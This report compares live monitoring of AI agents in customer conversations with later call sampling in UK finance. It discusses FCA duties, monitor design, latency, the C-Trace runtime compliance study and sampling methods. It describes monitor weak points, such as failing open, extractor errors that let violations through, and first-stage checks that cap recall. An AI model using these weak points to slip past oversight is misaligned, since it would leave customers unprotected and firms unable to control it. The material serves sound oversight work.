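# Real-time monitoring of AI agent conversations compared with after-the-fact sampling

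## Deployed agents, the harms at issue and two separate choices

Companies have long checked how their staff treat customers on the telephone, usually by recording calls and having a supervisor listen to a few of them later. AI agents now handle some of those conversations, speaking and writing to customers about debts, insurance, bills and health. A company that uses an agent needs to know when it has failed a customer, preferably before the customer complains or the company has to report a breach to its regulator. It has two main ways to find out. In live monitoring, software analyses the conversation while there is still time to change it. In post-conversation review, people or software check the conversation after it has ended. The most familiar form of review is call sampling, in which people check a small selected share of conversations.

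The question is especially pressing in UK retail finance because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct there, has set out in some detail what firms owe to customers in difficulty and what they must monitor.

### What a deployed agent does, and how common such agents are

A deployed agent is an AI system that talks to real customers by voice or text and may also act for them, for example by setting up a payment. A typical voice agent works in a loop, which starts when software transcribes what the customer says. A large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to generate text, then writes a reply based on the transcript, the company's instructions and the customer's account details. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. (Some newer systems work on the sound directly.) Before it replies, the model can also use other software to look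 up a balance, change an address or book a payment. Each uninterrupted message from the customer or the agent, spoken or written, counts as one turn.

Older chatbots followed scripts and could handle only requests that their designers had foreseen. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, describes newer systems as able to interpret more varied language. It sorts uses of AI by the human's role, which ranges from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to approver, who authorises the key steps, to observer, who sets limits in advance and watches the results. Its customer service example of the observer role is an AI that settles a request from start to finish while people review quality checks and complaints. A member of staff who approves every repayment plan provides a check on the agent, but if the agent agrees the plan alone, nobody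 at the company learns what happened in the conversation except through monitoring or from the customer.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), gives a rough idea of how many firms have got that far. CCAF surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, and about a quarter had deployed it. CCAF defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through their own sequence of steps anywhere in the business, so the figures cover agents that write software as well as those that collect debts. Firms also volunteered to take part and described themselves, and CCAF warns that those keenest on AI may have been more likely to reply. Mills quotes another figure from the same survey, 74% for AI-powered customer support, the leading front-office use, but that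 category can include tools that only suggest answers to human staff.

Figures for contact centres alone are lower. Ciklum and boost.ai (2026), in *41% of BFSI Organisations Have AI Pilots That Have Never Reached Production*, report on a survey of European banks, insurers and other financial companies. In the survey, 41% had pilots but nothing in full production, 32% had AI live in only one channel, and 4% had what the two companies call a fully agentic, integrated service. Both companies sell such systems and the finding helps them do so, so it deserves some caution. Gartner, a research and advisory company, reported in *Customers Are Three Times More Likely to Use Third-Party GenAI* (2026) that customers' use of company-provided chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022.

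If about a quarter of a sample keen on AI has deployed agentic AI for any purpose, the share of financial firms whose agents act for customers is probably well below that. Even so, *Scaling customer-facing AI* (PwC, 2025) lists support for debt resolution among the applications that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025.

### Shortfalls, vulnerability, breaches and complaints

A shortfall is anything the agent says, omits or does that falls below what the company owed the customer, whether or not it breaks a rule. The definition includes omissions because an agent can fail a customer without saying anything false or forbidden.

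Vulnerability means personal circumstances that make a customer especially susceptible to harm. The idea comes from the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), in which the regulator names four drivers:

- Health: conditions or illnesses that affect day-to-day tasks, including mental health conditions and addiction.
- Life events: bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship, domestic abuse, new caring responsibilities.
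- Resilience: a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, for instance because of heavy debts, small savings or an erratic income.
- Capability: little knowledge of financial matters or confidence with money, or poor literacy, English or digital skills.

The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and warns that its drivers overlap. For example, a bereavement can lead to mental ill-health or low resilience. The FCA estimated that 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53% in October 2020, during the pandemic. Not all of these people will be vulnerable in practice, but they are more likely to need something that other customers do not.

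The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* reports that 44% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had had a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of other customers. Only 42% of those in vulnerable circumstances say they have told a firm about them, so an agent often has to work from signs, which may be no more than half a sentence in an answer about something else.

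A breach is a shortfall that breaks a legal or regulatory requirement, so not every shortfall is a breach. The FCA's guidance on vulnerability, for example, uses "must" for actions that a rule or principle requires and "should" for actions the FCA thinks a firm ought to consider. Firms need not take any specific action the guidance describes, as long as they meet the underlying principles and treat customers fairly.

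The FCA defines a *complaint* as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", about a financial service, in which the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience.

Apart from the fact that a breach is always a shortfall, any of these can occur without the others. Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, gives a case of vulnerability without a shortfall. Her charity, Money and Mental Health, had a tester pose as a bank customer and tell the bank's chatbot about a mental health problem that was affecting the tester's spending. Within about a minute the chatbot had recognised the disclosure and passed the conversation to a member of staff. When the tester was uncomfortable with using the telephone, the adviser moved the conversation to a specialist team in the same chat. (This was one test, at a bank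 that the charity had worked with for years, so it shows what is possible and not what is usual.)

The remaining examples are invented. An agent that gives a well-off, healthy customer the wrong payment date has fallen short, even though the customer is not vulnerable. An agent that responds to news of a death with a cheerful stock phrase but then handles the account correctly has treated the customer badly, though it may not have broken any rule. Omitting a legally required statement is a breach even if the customer never notices or complains. A customer can also complain in good faith about a fee that the firm charged correctly and the agent explained well.

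Complaints are a poor measure of shortfalls. Some concern conversations in which nothing went wrong, many shortfalls never lead to a complaint, and the complaints that do follow a shortfall arrive late. The FCA found in *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) that firms sometimes relied on lagging indicators.

### A customer in arrears

An invented case illustrates these terms. A customer who has fallen behind on her loan repayments is on the phone to her lender's voice agent. The agent speaks first, and turns are numbered across both speakers. At turn 4 she says that she has not kept up with the post since her husband died. At turn 9 the agent agrees a repayment plan with her without having asked about her circumstances. The lender takes the first payment the next morning, and five weeks later she complains.

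Her remark at turn 4 is a sign of vulnerability under at least one driver, life events. It may also point to low resilience, since the household could have lost an income. If she has not been opening her post, she may never have read the lender's letters about the arrears. The agent could have asked at turn 5 or turn 7. By turn 9 it has committed her to payments without knowing whether she can afford them, which completes the shortfall. A monitor can still prevent this if it reacts between turn 4 and turn 9, but after that it can only help to put it right.

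It is less clear whether the lender has also committed a breach. She might easily afford the plan, or it might take money she needs for the funeral bill, and neither the agent nor the lender can know without asking. If the lender does no monitoring, it first learns of the matter from the complaint.

Suppose that this lender's agent holds 10,000 conversations a day and that 50 of them contain a missed vulnerability, meaning that a sign appeared and the agent did nothing about it. These figures are invented for illustration, and a real deployment could be much better or much worse. In this example, the prevalence, or true share of conversations that contain a given shortfall, is 0.5%. If the FCA's survey figures held for this lender, several thousand of each day's callers would have some characteristic of vulnerability, but in most of their conversations it would never come up or the agent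 would deal with it properly.

### What the Consumer Duty asks firms to monitor

The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes customers receive from its products, communications and customer support. From this monitoring, the firm must be able to determine whether it is selling people products designed to meet their needs, whether those products are fair value, whether customers have the right information to make timely and informed decisions, and whether they get the support they need. The firm must also be able to identify any group of customers that fares differently from another group with the same product, and any customers harmed by its acts or omissions. If it finds that customers are not getting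 these outcomes, or may not get them, it must take appropriate action, and it needs processes for finding the root causes. Firms also have a separate obligation to tell the FCA anything of which it would reasonably expect notice.

The call with the bereaved customer falls under several of these headings, most obviously support and harm by omission. Under PRIN 2A.9, how often a firm monitors and what kind of information it collects depend on the type of firm, the product and the target market. The section sets no minimum share of conversations to check and no deadline for checking them. A lender could in principle satisfy it with live monitoring, later review or a mixture, provided that the results let the lender answer the questions above. PwC notes that UK regulators have said they do not intend to write separate rules for AI, and it expects the Consumer Duty to be one of the main standards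 by which the FCA assesses AI that deals with customers.

### When to check, and how much to check

The usual comparison between live monitoring and call sampling combines two decisions. A firm has to decide whether to check conversations as they happen or afterwards, and whether to check all of them or a selection. Neither decision determines the other, as the table shows for the invented lender.

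| | Every conversation | A selection |
|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | Software analyses all 10,000 conversations a day as they happen | Software or a supervisor follows some conversations as they happen, for instance only those about arrears |
| After the conversation | Software reviews all 10,000 transcripts, for instance overnight | Call sampling: people check a small share of the recordings or transcripts |

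When to check conversations and how many to check are easily confused because people used to do nearly all the checking. They listened to recordings and could get through only a few calls, so checks were both late and limited. Software can analyse every conversation and do it live, and these two features now tend to come together. Mills draws roughly this contrast, between periodic review with manual sampling and continuous monitoring by firms. But a lender can run software over every transcript each night, which covers every conversation without checking any of them live.

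Live analysis of every call could catch the bereaved customer's remark before turn 9, if the software can detect a sign that slight. Live analysis of selected calls could do the same only if hers is selected. A rule that selects all arrears calls would include it, but a random draw probably would not. Overnight review of every call would be too late to change the conversation, but the results might reach somebody before the morning's payment. Call sampling will most likely miss her call.

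Separating timing from coverage also matters when weighing evidence. Suppose a supplier shows that its live system finds ten times as many missed vulnerabilities as a firm's call sampling did. The two methods differ in timing, in the amount checked and usually in who does the checking, so the firm cannot tell from the result alone which difference produced the gain. Most of it might come from looking at every conversation, in which case overnight review would find nearly as many. To measure the effect of speed, the firm would have to compare live analysis of every conversation with later review of every conversation, ideally using the same software. Measuring the effect of coverage would require varying only the share of conversations checked, with the same timing and reviewer. Arguments against live monitoring need the same care. The argument that an experienced person hears things software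 misses is about the reviewer, so it counts against overnight software as much as against live software.

A firm can also use more than one of the approaches in the table. The invented lender might monitor only arrears calls live, review every transcript overnight, and have people check a random selection of both, partly to find out what the software misses.

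## Monitoring conversations as they happen: how it works and the case for it

A live monitor has to capture the words of a conversation, look for shortfalls in them and act on what it finds. Each step can fail differently, as the call with the bereaved customer shows.

### From the customer's words to a flag

In a text chat, the monitor receives exactly what the customer and the agent wrote. On the telephone it receives sound, which software must transcribe before most detectors can use it. Reusing the agent's transcript saves time, but the monitor then works from the same transcription errors. If the software transcribes "since my husband died" as "since my husband tried" at turn 4, neither the agent nor the monitor can detect the bereavement from that turn. A second, independent transcription would reduce that risk but cost more. Agents that work directly on sound may produce no transcript,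 in which case the monitor has to make one.

Even an accurate transcript can mislead a monitor. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a review of 136 works, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out that a transcript is an imperfect record of what people heard and what the system did. If the agent writes three sentences, ending with a question about the customer's circumstances, and the customer interrupts after the first, a monitor that reads only the written reply will count the question as asked even though she never heard it. One system in the review avoids this by treating the audio played to the customer as the authoritative history. The monitor also needs a record of what the agent does in other software, such as booking a payment, because the transcript may not show it.

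The monitor then reads the new turn together with some of the earlier ones, and the stretch it reads at once is called its window. At turn 9 the agent might say "I've set up £80 a month, starting tomorrow", which is fine on its own but a shortfall given what was said at turn 4. A window that covers only the latest exchange will miss this, while one that covers the whole call takes longer to process as the call goes on. As a compromise, the monitor can keep a running list of facts, so that "possible bereavement, turn 4, not followed up" stays in the window however long the call lasts.

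Many monitors work in two stages. Aveni, an Edinburgh company that sells AI to financial firms, advertises one such product in *Oversight for every AI agent conversation*. The company says a fast scan checks every agent reply for conduct risks, signs of vulnerability and improper advice. If the scan flags something, a deeper analysis compares the conversation with the firm's policies and the regulator's rules, then gives a confidence score, the rule concerned and the relevant passage. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe the same division at the AI developer Anthropic. Its real-time filters run a light check on all traffic and reserve the analysis that needs more computing for the small share flagged. This cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%.

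This arrangement has a weakness, because the second check examines only what the first one flags. If the first check flags 90% of missed vulnerabilities and the second confirms 90% of those, the monitor's recall is 81%, and no improvement to the second check can raise it above 90%. A firm therefore has reason to make the first check highly sensitive and use the second to remove false alarms.

Finally, the monitor compares the result with a threshold and selects an action. The firm must also decide in advance what happens if the check does not finish in time. It can let the reply through (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). Failing open keeps the conversation moving, but the difficult checks may be the most likely to run late.

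### Before the customer receives a reply, or just after

A monitor can hold each reply until the check finishes, or let the reply through and check it at the same time. Holding is the only way to stop a bad reply from reaching the customer, but it adds delay, which a caller hears as silence.

Negi and colleagues cite a voice system, built from separate transcription, language and speech models, that took 755 milliseconds to produce its first sound. A 100-millisecond check would lengthen that wait by about 13%, and a 750-millisecond check would roughly double it. The figure is only a guide because it comes from a single system on its own hosting, but it suggests that checking a reply before delivering it on a phone call can take a few hundred milliseconds at most. That is ample time for fixed rules and enough for a small classifier, but tight for a language model that has to reason about a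 policy.

Two techniques can make time for checks. Language models usually write faster than a synthesiser speaks, so the monitor can check the second sentence while the customer listens to the first, and only the first check adds silence. The agent can also start preparing its reply before the customer finishes speaking. Negi and colleagues describe a method that does this by predicting when the customer will finish. It cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but required 28.4% more speculative computing, meaning work the system may have to throw away. Its developers wanted faster replies, but a firm could use some of the time saved for checking.

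Text conversations allow more time for checks, because a customer who types a message expects to wait while the other side writes. A delay of a second or two would probably go unnoticed, and that is enough time for a language model to check the whole reply before it appears.

Checking a reply just after delivery gives the monitor until the agent's next relevant turn. Suppose each turn in the bereaved customer's call lasts ten seconds. A monitor that starts work at the end of turn 4 has 20 seconds before turn 7 begins and 40 seconds before turn 9. It has longer in a text chat where she takes a minute to answer each message. For an omission, checking just after delivery is nearly as good as holding the reply, because the agent can still ask the missed question a little later. It doesn't help when a statement does immediate harm that can't be undone, such as when the agent reads a customer's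 new address to an abusive former partner.

Actions need more care than words. As Negi and colleagues note, stopping the agent's speech does not necessarily stop an action already under way. A monitor might cut the agent off in the middle of turn 9 while the payment request travels on to the lender's booking system, and the money would still leave the customer's account in the morning. To prevent that, the monitor has to sit between the agent and the booking system and approve each request before it goes through. This matters more as agents do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools which act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. (The figure covers agents of every kind.)

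A lender could sensibly use both approaches. It could check the few replies and requests that commit the customer to something or disclose personal data before sending them, and check everything else just after delivery.

### What a monitor can do about a flag

Five actions are open to the monitor on the bereaved customer's call:

- Block. At turn 9 the monitor stops both the agent's message and the booking. This prevents the payment, but the customer is left with a silence or a stock phrase unless something else follows.
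- Rewrite. The monitor changes the reply before she hears it, for instance by replacing the offer of a plan with a question about how her income has changed. Rewriting works best where the wording is fixed, as with a legally required statement. With a grieving customer, a sentence spliced in by a second system could easily sound wrong.
- Prompt the agent. After turn 4 the monitor sends the agent an instruction that the customer cannot see: ask about her circumstances before discussing payments. The agent then puts the question in its own words at turn 5 or turn 7, provided that it follows the instruction.
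- Hand over to a person. The monitor passes the call and its transcript to a specialist team, much as the bank's chatbot did in the test by Money and Mental Health. It needs a specialist who is free at that moment.
- Alert a supervisor. The call carries on while the monitor notifies someone who can read the transcript and join in. If the supervisor opens the alert after turn 9, it is too late to prevent the plan but perhaps early enough to cancel the payment.

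The last two rely on people, and a lender can easily overestimate how much those people can do. Srikumar and Nguyen say that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. Mills argues that any firm that puts a person in the loop must also be clear about what that person should do, what information they receive and when they can intervene.

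The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action. An unnecessary prompt adds one extra question, which a customer who is coping well may not notice. An unnecessary block interrupts a sound conversation, and an unnecessary handover occupies a specialist whom another caller needs. It makes sense to prompt on weak evidence and to block only when the evidence is strong or the harm would be hard to undo. For this call, a prompt after turn 4 with a block in reserve at turn 9 would work well.

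### Keywords, classifiers and language models

All of this presupposes that the monitor noticed something. Detectors fall into three broad kinds, which firms often combine.

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as a list of keywords or a pattern of characters. A rule that looks for "died" or "funeral" would catch turn 4 almost instantly, and anyone could see why. But it would also flag "my phone died" and miss "it's just me in the house now". Rules suit text with a fixed form, such as a card number, a banned phrase or a required statement.

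Rules can also fail because they don't account for context. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested a filter that blocked any use of software involving payment details, dates of birth, government identity numbers or health data. It raised no false alarms with a shop's agent or an airline's. But it intervened in 98% to 100% of legitimate conversations with a bank's agent that checked new customers' identities, because identity checks require such details.

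A classifier is trained on many past conversations that people have labelled as containing, say, a sign of vulnerability or not. It learns which wording tends to go with the label and then scores each new turn, and the firm decides how high a score triggers a flag. A good classifier can catch paraphrases that no keyword list contains and is still fast enough to run on every turn. But it gives little indication of why a turn got its score, and it may do badly on kinds of vulnerability that were rare in its training examples.

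Some classifiers score a reply while the agent is still generating it, so the monitor can stop the reply partway through, possibly before the synthesiser speaks the offending words. This works best for things the agent must never say. Omissions are harder to catch because they don't happen at a particular word. An agent that hasn't asked about the death by turn 5 may still ask at turn 7.

The third kind of detector is a language model that applies a written standard. The firm gives the model its policy in ordinary prose, for example that the agent must ask how a bereavement has affected a customer before agreeing any payments. The model reads the conversation, decides whether the agent met the standard and identifies the turn where the agent failed to meet it. It can catch omissions and take context into account, and the firm can change the standard by editing a paragraph. But it is the slowest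 of the three, and its answer can change with the wording of the instructions.

The firm must choose which model judges the conversations. Aveni argues against having the agent's own model assess its replies, and uses separate small language models trained on UK finance. It says independent assessors work better but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since a model that misread turn 4 may well misread it again. However, a different model trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

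Kahani and colleagues found evidence of a weakness in detectors that look at one message at a time. They tested Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, which combines patterns with trained models. It wrongly intervened in at most 2% of legitimate conversations and caught many cases in which an agent handled more personal data than it needed, but it missed nearly all the violations that depended on something earlier in the conversation, such as whether the customer had given consent.

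### Turning obligations into conditions on the order of events

Kahani and colleagues designed their own monitor, C-Trace, to deal with that weakness. It covers four principles of the EU's personal data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and treats each as a condition on the order of events in a conversation.

C-Trace sits between the agent and the services it uses, and records each step as one of six types of event: a customer's message, an agent's message, a request to other software, the result of that request, a consent, or a demand to erase data. A component called the extractor labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains. Most purposes, such as customer support or marketing, come from the company's policy, which assigns one to each of the agent's tools. The table gives the four conditions with examples from a shop's agent.

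| Principle | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | If a purpose requires consent, the customer's consent to it must come before any use of data for that purpose | The agent sends a marketing email with no opt-in on record |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the company's declared list | The agent exports customer data for analytics, which the shop never declared |
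| Data minimisation | A request to other software may carry only data that one of its purposes needs | The agent adds a date of birth to an order look-up |
| Erasure | After a customer demands erasure, no later event may disclose that customer's data | The agent reads out the address of a customer who has demanded erasure |

The erasure condition is that for any two events eᵢ and eⱼ with i < j, if eᵢ is a demand for erasure by person s, then eⱼ does not disclose information about s. A filter that checked only eⱼ, the later message containing an address, could not detect the violation. C-Trace accepts consent only as an event from the company's own consent system, such as a ticked opt-in box, and never infers it from what someone writes in the chat.

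When a new event arrives, the monitor labels it, adds it to the sequence, tests the conditions, and then forwards, redacts or blocks it. It tests redacted events again. It removes blocked events from the sequence the agent sees but keeps them, with the reason, in a separate audit record. Later events can't undo a violation, so the monitor needs to test only the newest one. In the study, testing the conditions took a median of 1.8 millionths of a second per event, a negligible delay even in a phone call. A more elaborate extractor than the study's pattern-matching one would add to the total time.

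Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated agents: the shop assistant, an airline's customer service agent, an agent with access to clinical records, and the bank agent that checks new customers' identities. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the leading ones. The researchers set the model up never to refuse a request, so any protection would come from the monitor alone. For each agent they used 400 dialogues meant to produce a violation and 100 legitimate ones, including 50 in which the customer volunteered sensitive information or otherwise came close to a violation.

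With no monitor, the shop and bank agents broke the consent condition in every dialogue that tested it. With the monitor in place and the facts extracted exactly, no violation got through and no legitimate conversation set off an alarm. These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor that has all the right facts, and whose conditions match the researchers' definition of a violation, can hardly miss one. Kahani and colleagues describe the result as a check on the logic and warn that it does not guarantee performance in real use.

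The researchers also asked a language model to judge a sample of the violations using only the text of the GDPR articles. It agreed with their classification in 88% of 251 cases, but in only 71% of those about consent, where the law leaves more room for interpretation. Such a monitor therefore enforces one interpretation of the law, even when its facts are correct.

The more informative test measured how the extractor's mistakes affect the monitor. The researchers randomly hid some of the labels from the monitor and counted the violations it missed. Separately, they added wrong labels and counted the false alarms. The table shows the worst result across the four agents at each level of error.

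| Labels removed or wrongly added | Highest share of violations missed | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The condition on purposes missed nothing at any level of label removal, but only because the test left the purpose labels in place. The other three conditions did worse as more labels were removed. Kahani and colleagues conclude that the monitor's reliability depends more on the extractor than on the rules, and they advise companies to fail closed where a label is doubtful. Removing labels at random probably understates the problem in real use, because an extractor that struggles with a regional accent or a second language would fail repeatedly for the same customers.

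The method can also be applied to the bereaved customer's call. The lender could require that, once a customer shows a sign of vulnerability, the agent asks about their circumstances before agreeing a plan. Software can test that condition instantly, but labelling the turns correctly is harder. The extractor has to label a remark about unopened post as a sign of vulnerability, and it must not label "how are you today?" as a question about her circumstances. Signs of vulnerability mostly lack the recognisable forms that email addresses and dates of birth have. If the extractor misses the sign at turn 4, the condition is never triggered and the monitor lets the plan through.

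If the 16% false-alarm rate carried over to the invented lender, the monitor would also wrongly intervene in about 1,600 of the 9,950 sound conversations each day. The study gives good reason to think that software can enforce rules about the order of events, but it did not test whether software can spot vulnerability.

### The case for checking live

The basic argument for live monitoring is that a review after the call cannot change the call. This matters most where the agent agrees repayment plans without staff approval, and a live monitor restores some sort of check.

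The Mills Review makes a broader version of this argument when it contrasts manual sampling with continuous monitoring. Mills writes that firms could "monitor activity continuously and respond quickly when patterns emerge", which he thinks could support earlier help for customers in difficulty. He reasons that AI models may change continuously instead of at fixed releases, draw on third-party inputs that the firm did not build, and can produce different outputs from the same input. A firm that tests its agent thoroughly before launch may therefore be running a rather different agent some months later. Mills concludes that governance has to extend beyond validation at launch to live monitoring, and reports that firms piloting and expanding AI in customer support and fraud detection are already moving that way.

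He also recommends that the FCA strengthen what it expects firms to demonstrate about outcomes and control. Firms would have to monitor their systems' behaviour, keep testing them in operation and have controls that detect when a system operates outside its expected bounds. The FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt the recommendation.

Mills offers a view of what firms could do, informed by what firms told him, but he does not measure the two methods against each other. Because "patterns" emerge over many conversations, continuous monitoring in this sense need not involve stepping into a call. The invented lender could discover from overnight reviews that its agent had ignored bereavements all week. Mills also writes that periodic review "may no longer be sufficient on its own", but he means the FCA's supervision of firms, particularly its ability to spot risks that spread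 across many of them, not firms' sampling of their own calls.

Hong Kong's banking regulator has shown interest in a similar idea. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, HKMA (2025), highlighted "A.I. vs. A.I." strategies, in which one AI system automatically checks the quality of another's output, when it announced the second group of projects in its testing programme for generative AI. The group comprised 27 uses of AI from 20 banks, with trials due to begin in early 2026. The HKMA presents automated checking as a way to improve accuracy and consistency at scale. It does not say whether the checks happen before a customer sees the output, so it supports automated checking only in general.

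Srikumar and Nguyen argue more directly for monitoring in real time, so that firms can "intervene before things go wrong". They consider the objection that firms would do better to limit what agents can do than to watch them. They agree that limits matter, but reply that a firm can set them only for the failures it has predicted, and that monitoring is there for the rest. That is a fair point, but any lender could predict the bereaved customer's case. A rule that the agent must ask about income before agreeing a plan would have prevented the shortfall at turn 9, whether or not a monitor noticed the death. Live monitoring adds more where the lender could not have written the rule in advance, but a detector also has the least information to work with in those cases.

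The two writers believe there is not yet mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the scale companies are deploying them. They advise companies to start by monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest, so that an agent checking a loan application gets more attention than one summarising a meeting.

Suppliers make the strongest claims. Aveni (2026) argues that assurance built on sampling, late reviews and human effort will "struggle to protect customer outcomes at the point they matter most". In a later post, it adds that regulated firms have based their quality checks on samples of 2% to 3% for two decades, and that this "falls apart" when one agent does the work of a thousand advisers. Aveni sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The comparison with advisers also needs qualifying, because a single agent may repeat one mistake where a thousand advisers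 would make different ones, and even a small sample can reveal a mistake that occurs often enough. Aveni also cites Bank of England roundtables held in February 2026 where, by its account, participants thought traditional model validation would become unsustainable, but validating a model is a different activity from sampling its calls.

Aveni bases part of its case on a pilot in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, a programme that gives firms computing power, synthetic data and expert support to try out AI. The FCA chose 22 firms from 132 applicants for the first round, which ended in January 2026. It says that taking part does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product.

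In the pilot, Aveni built an agent to give guidance on protection insurance, such as life cover, and tested its monitoring product on software-simulated conversations with the agent. The product looked for problems such as poor handling of vulnerable customers and unsupported claims, and compiled its findings into reports for risk and compliance staff. This is a sensible way to test an agent before launch, but simulated customers may show distress more plainly than real ones.

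Aveni claimed in the headline of its announcement that it had proved real-time assurance, and later wrote that the sandbox had confirmed its view of sampling "from the inside". It published no measured results with either statement, such as how many shortfalls the simulated conversations contained, how many the monitor found, how often it raised a false alarm or how long it took. The percentages in the announcement, including the figure that only 2% of companies have adequate safeguards on their AI, come from industry research, not the pilot. In February 2026 Aveni still planned to refine the models that matter most for live monitoring, which would insert required statements, steer conversations and block risky replies as they happened.

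On its product page, Aveni now offers to block, redact or escalate risky behaviour during a conversation. A heading on the page reads "in production", but further down Aveni invites firms to join while the product is in "early access". Aveni also promises deeper review without affecting the customer's experience, although in the announcement it acknowledged that every installation involves a trade-off between speed, safety and customer experience. The delays in voice systems are more consistent with that acknowledgement than with the promise.

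Better evidence may come from AI Live Testing, a separate FCA scheme in which firms test AI in real use under closer supervision. Aveni said it would apply to the scheme before deploying its product more widely. According to FF News, the second group of firms began testing in April 2026, and an evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027.

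## Checking conversations after they end: how it works and the case for it

Reviewing a conversation after it ends cannot change what happened in it, but the reviewer, whether a person or software, can see how it turned out, take time to analyze it and compare it with others.

### How call sampling works

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on HSBC describes how the bank sampled its calls in 2017 and 2018. Each month a randomiser picked four calls for every member of staff who dealt with customers in arrears, and the team leader checked them. A separate quality team then rechecked ten calls for each team manager to see whether the managers were marking accurately. Two teams also traced one customer's full history each month and looked for lessons.

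Reviewers usually mark a call on a scoresheet. Some questions are factual, such as whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity, while others need judgement, such as whether a repayment plan suited the customer. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2020) on Lloyds, the group's reviewers marked calls under five headings: the decision reached, recognition and access, fact-finding, communication and timeliness.

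How the firm combines the marks matters as much as the questions. If it averages them, an agent that greets the customer and explains the plan clearly but ignores a bereavement may still score 90%. If any serious failure fails the whole call, the same conversation scores zero.

Second marking keeps reviewers consistent. Two people mark the same calls independently, compare their answers and settle what the standard means where they differ. The share of calls on which they agree can be misleading when shortfalls are rare, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

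κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of calls on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags a call. Suppose that in 100 calls both reviewers flag the same two, the first reviewer flags three others, and the second flags four different ones. They agree on 93 calls, but they would agree on about 90 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

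Feedback and remediation come after marking. A team leader coaches a member of staff who missed something. With an AI agent, the lender changes the instructions, the model or the actions the agent may take, then reruns old conversations to see whether the change worked. The lender also has to put things right for the customer. For the bereaved customer, that means calling her, reviewing the plan and refunding any payment she could not afford, then looking for other customers the agent treated the same way.

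A firm can get this last step wrong by treating each failure as a one-off. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on TSB, another UK bank, criticises reviewers who often blamed unfair outcomes on staff error and did not ask whether policies or training had caused the errors. A lender with one AI agent can make a similar mistake by adding a line to the agent's instructions after every bad call without asking why bad calls keep happening.

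### Choosing which conversations to check

Picking four calls for each member of staff is a sensible way to assess each person. But if the lender did the same for an AI agent that holds 10,000 conversations a day, it would check only four of about 300,000 conversations a month. The lender has to choose by type of conversation instead. The table shows three ways to pick 200 calls a day.

| Design | How the lender picks the calls | What it is good for | Main weakness |
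|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every call has the same 2% chance | Showing how the agent performs overall, including faults nobody suspected | Reviewers spend most of their time on routine, sound calls |
| Stratified | It divides calls into groups and draws from each, say 100 from arrears calls and 100 from the rest | Making sure that small but important groups get attention, and comparing groups | The lender must define the groups in advance and reweight the results to get an overall figure |
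| Risk-weighted | It favours calls with signs of trouble, such as a mention of a death, a failed payment or a complaint | Finding customers who need help | It reveals little about calls without those signs, and makes the agent look worse than it is |

Suppose that 1,000 of the day's calls are about arrears and that these contain 40 of the 50 missed vulnerabilities. The random selection would contain one missed vulnerability on average, and the stratified selection about four. A risk-weighted selection could contain more, but only for customers who give signs the lender has thought of. For example, a search for mentions of death would miss a widower who says only that he is cooking for one now.

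Banks mix these designs. From August 2018, HSBC selected customers for its fuller history reviews both at random and by theme. TSB tested at least 100 customer contacts a month and at least 40 complaints. Testing complaints amounts to risk-weighted selection, since those customers were already unhappy.

Sample design also affects how to read the results. The FCA required both banks to appoint a skilled person, an outside expert who reviews a firm and reports to the regulator. The skilled persons found unfair outcomes in 44% of 198 files at HSBC and 55% of 400 at TSB. Neither figure is a rate for all customers in arrears. HSBC's skilled person acknowledged that its sample contained too many late-stage cases. TSB's sample over-represented customers who had spent a long time in collections, relative to the 90% or so whose cases resolved themselves quickly.

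The invented lender would probably do best to have its reviewers check a random selection of calls large enough to reveal faults that nobody expected, and spend the rest of their time on arrears calls and calls with signs of trouble.

### How many calls firms check

Writers often claim that firms review 1% to 5% of their calls, but most of the figures come from companies with something to sell. Aveni's figure is 2% to 3%, and Google Cloud, which sells automated scoring, claims that manual review often covers less than 1%. *AI mastery in customer care*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts it below 5%. An academic paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), also gives less than 5%, but as background rather than as its own finding.

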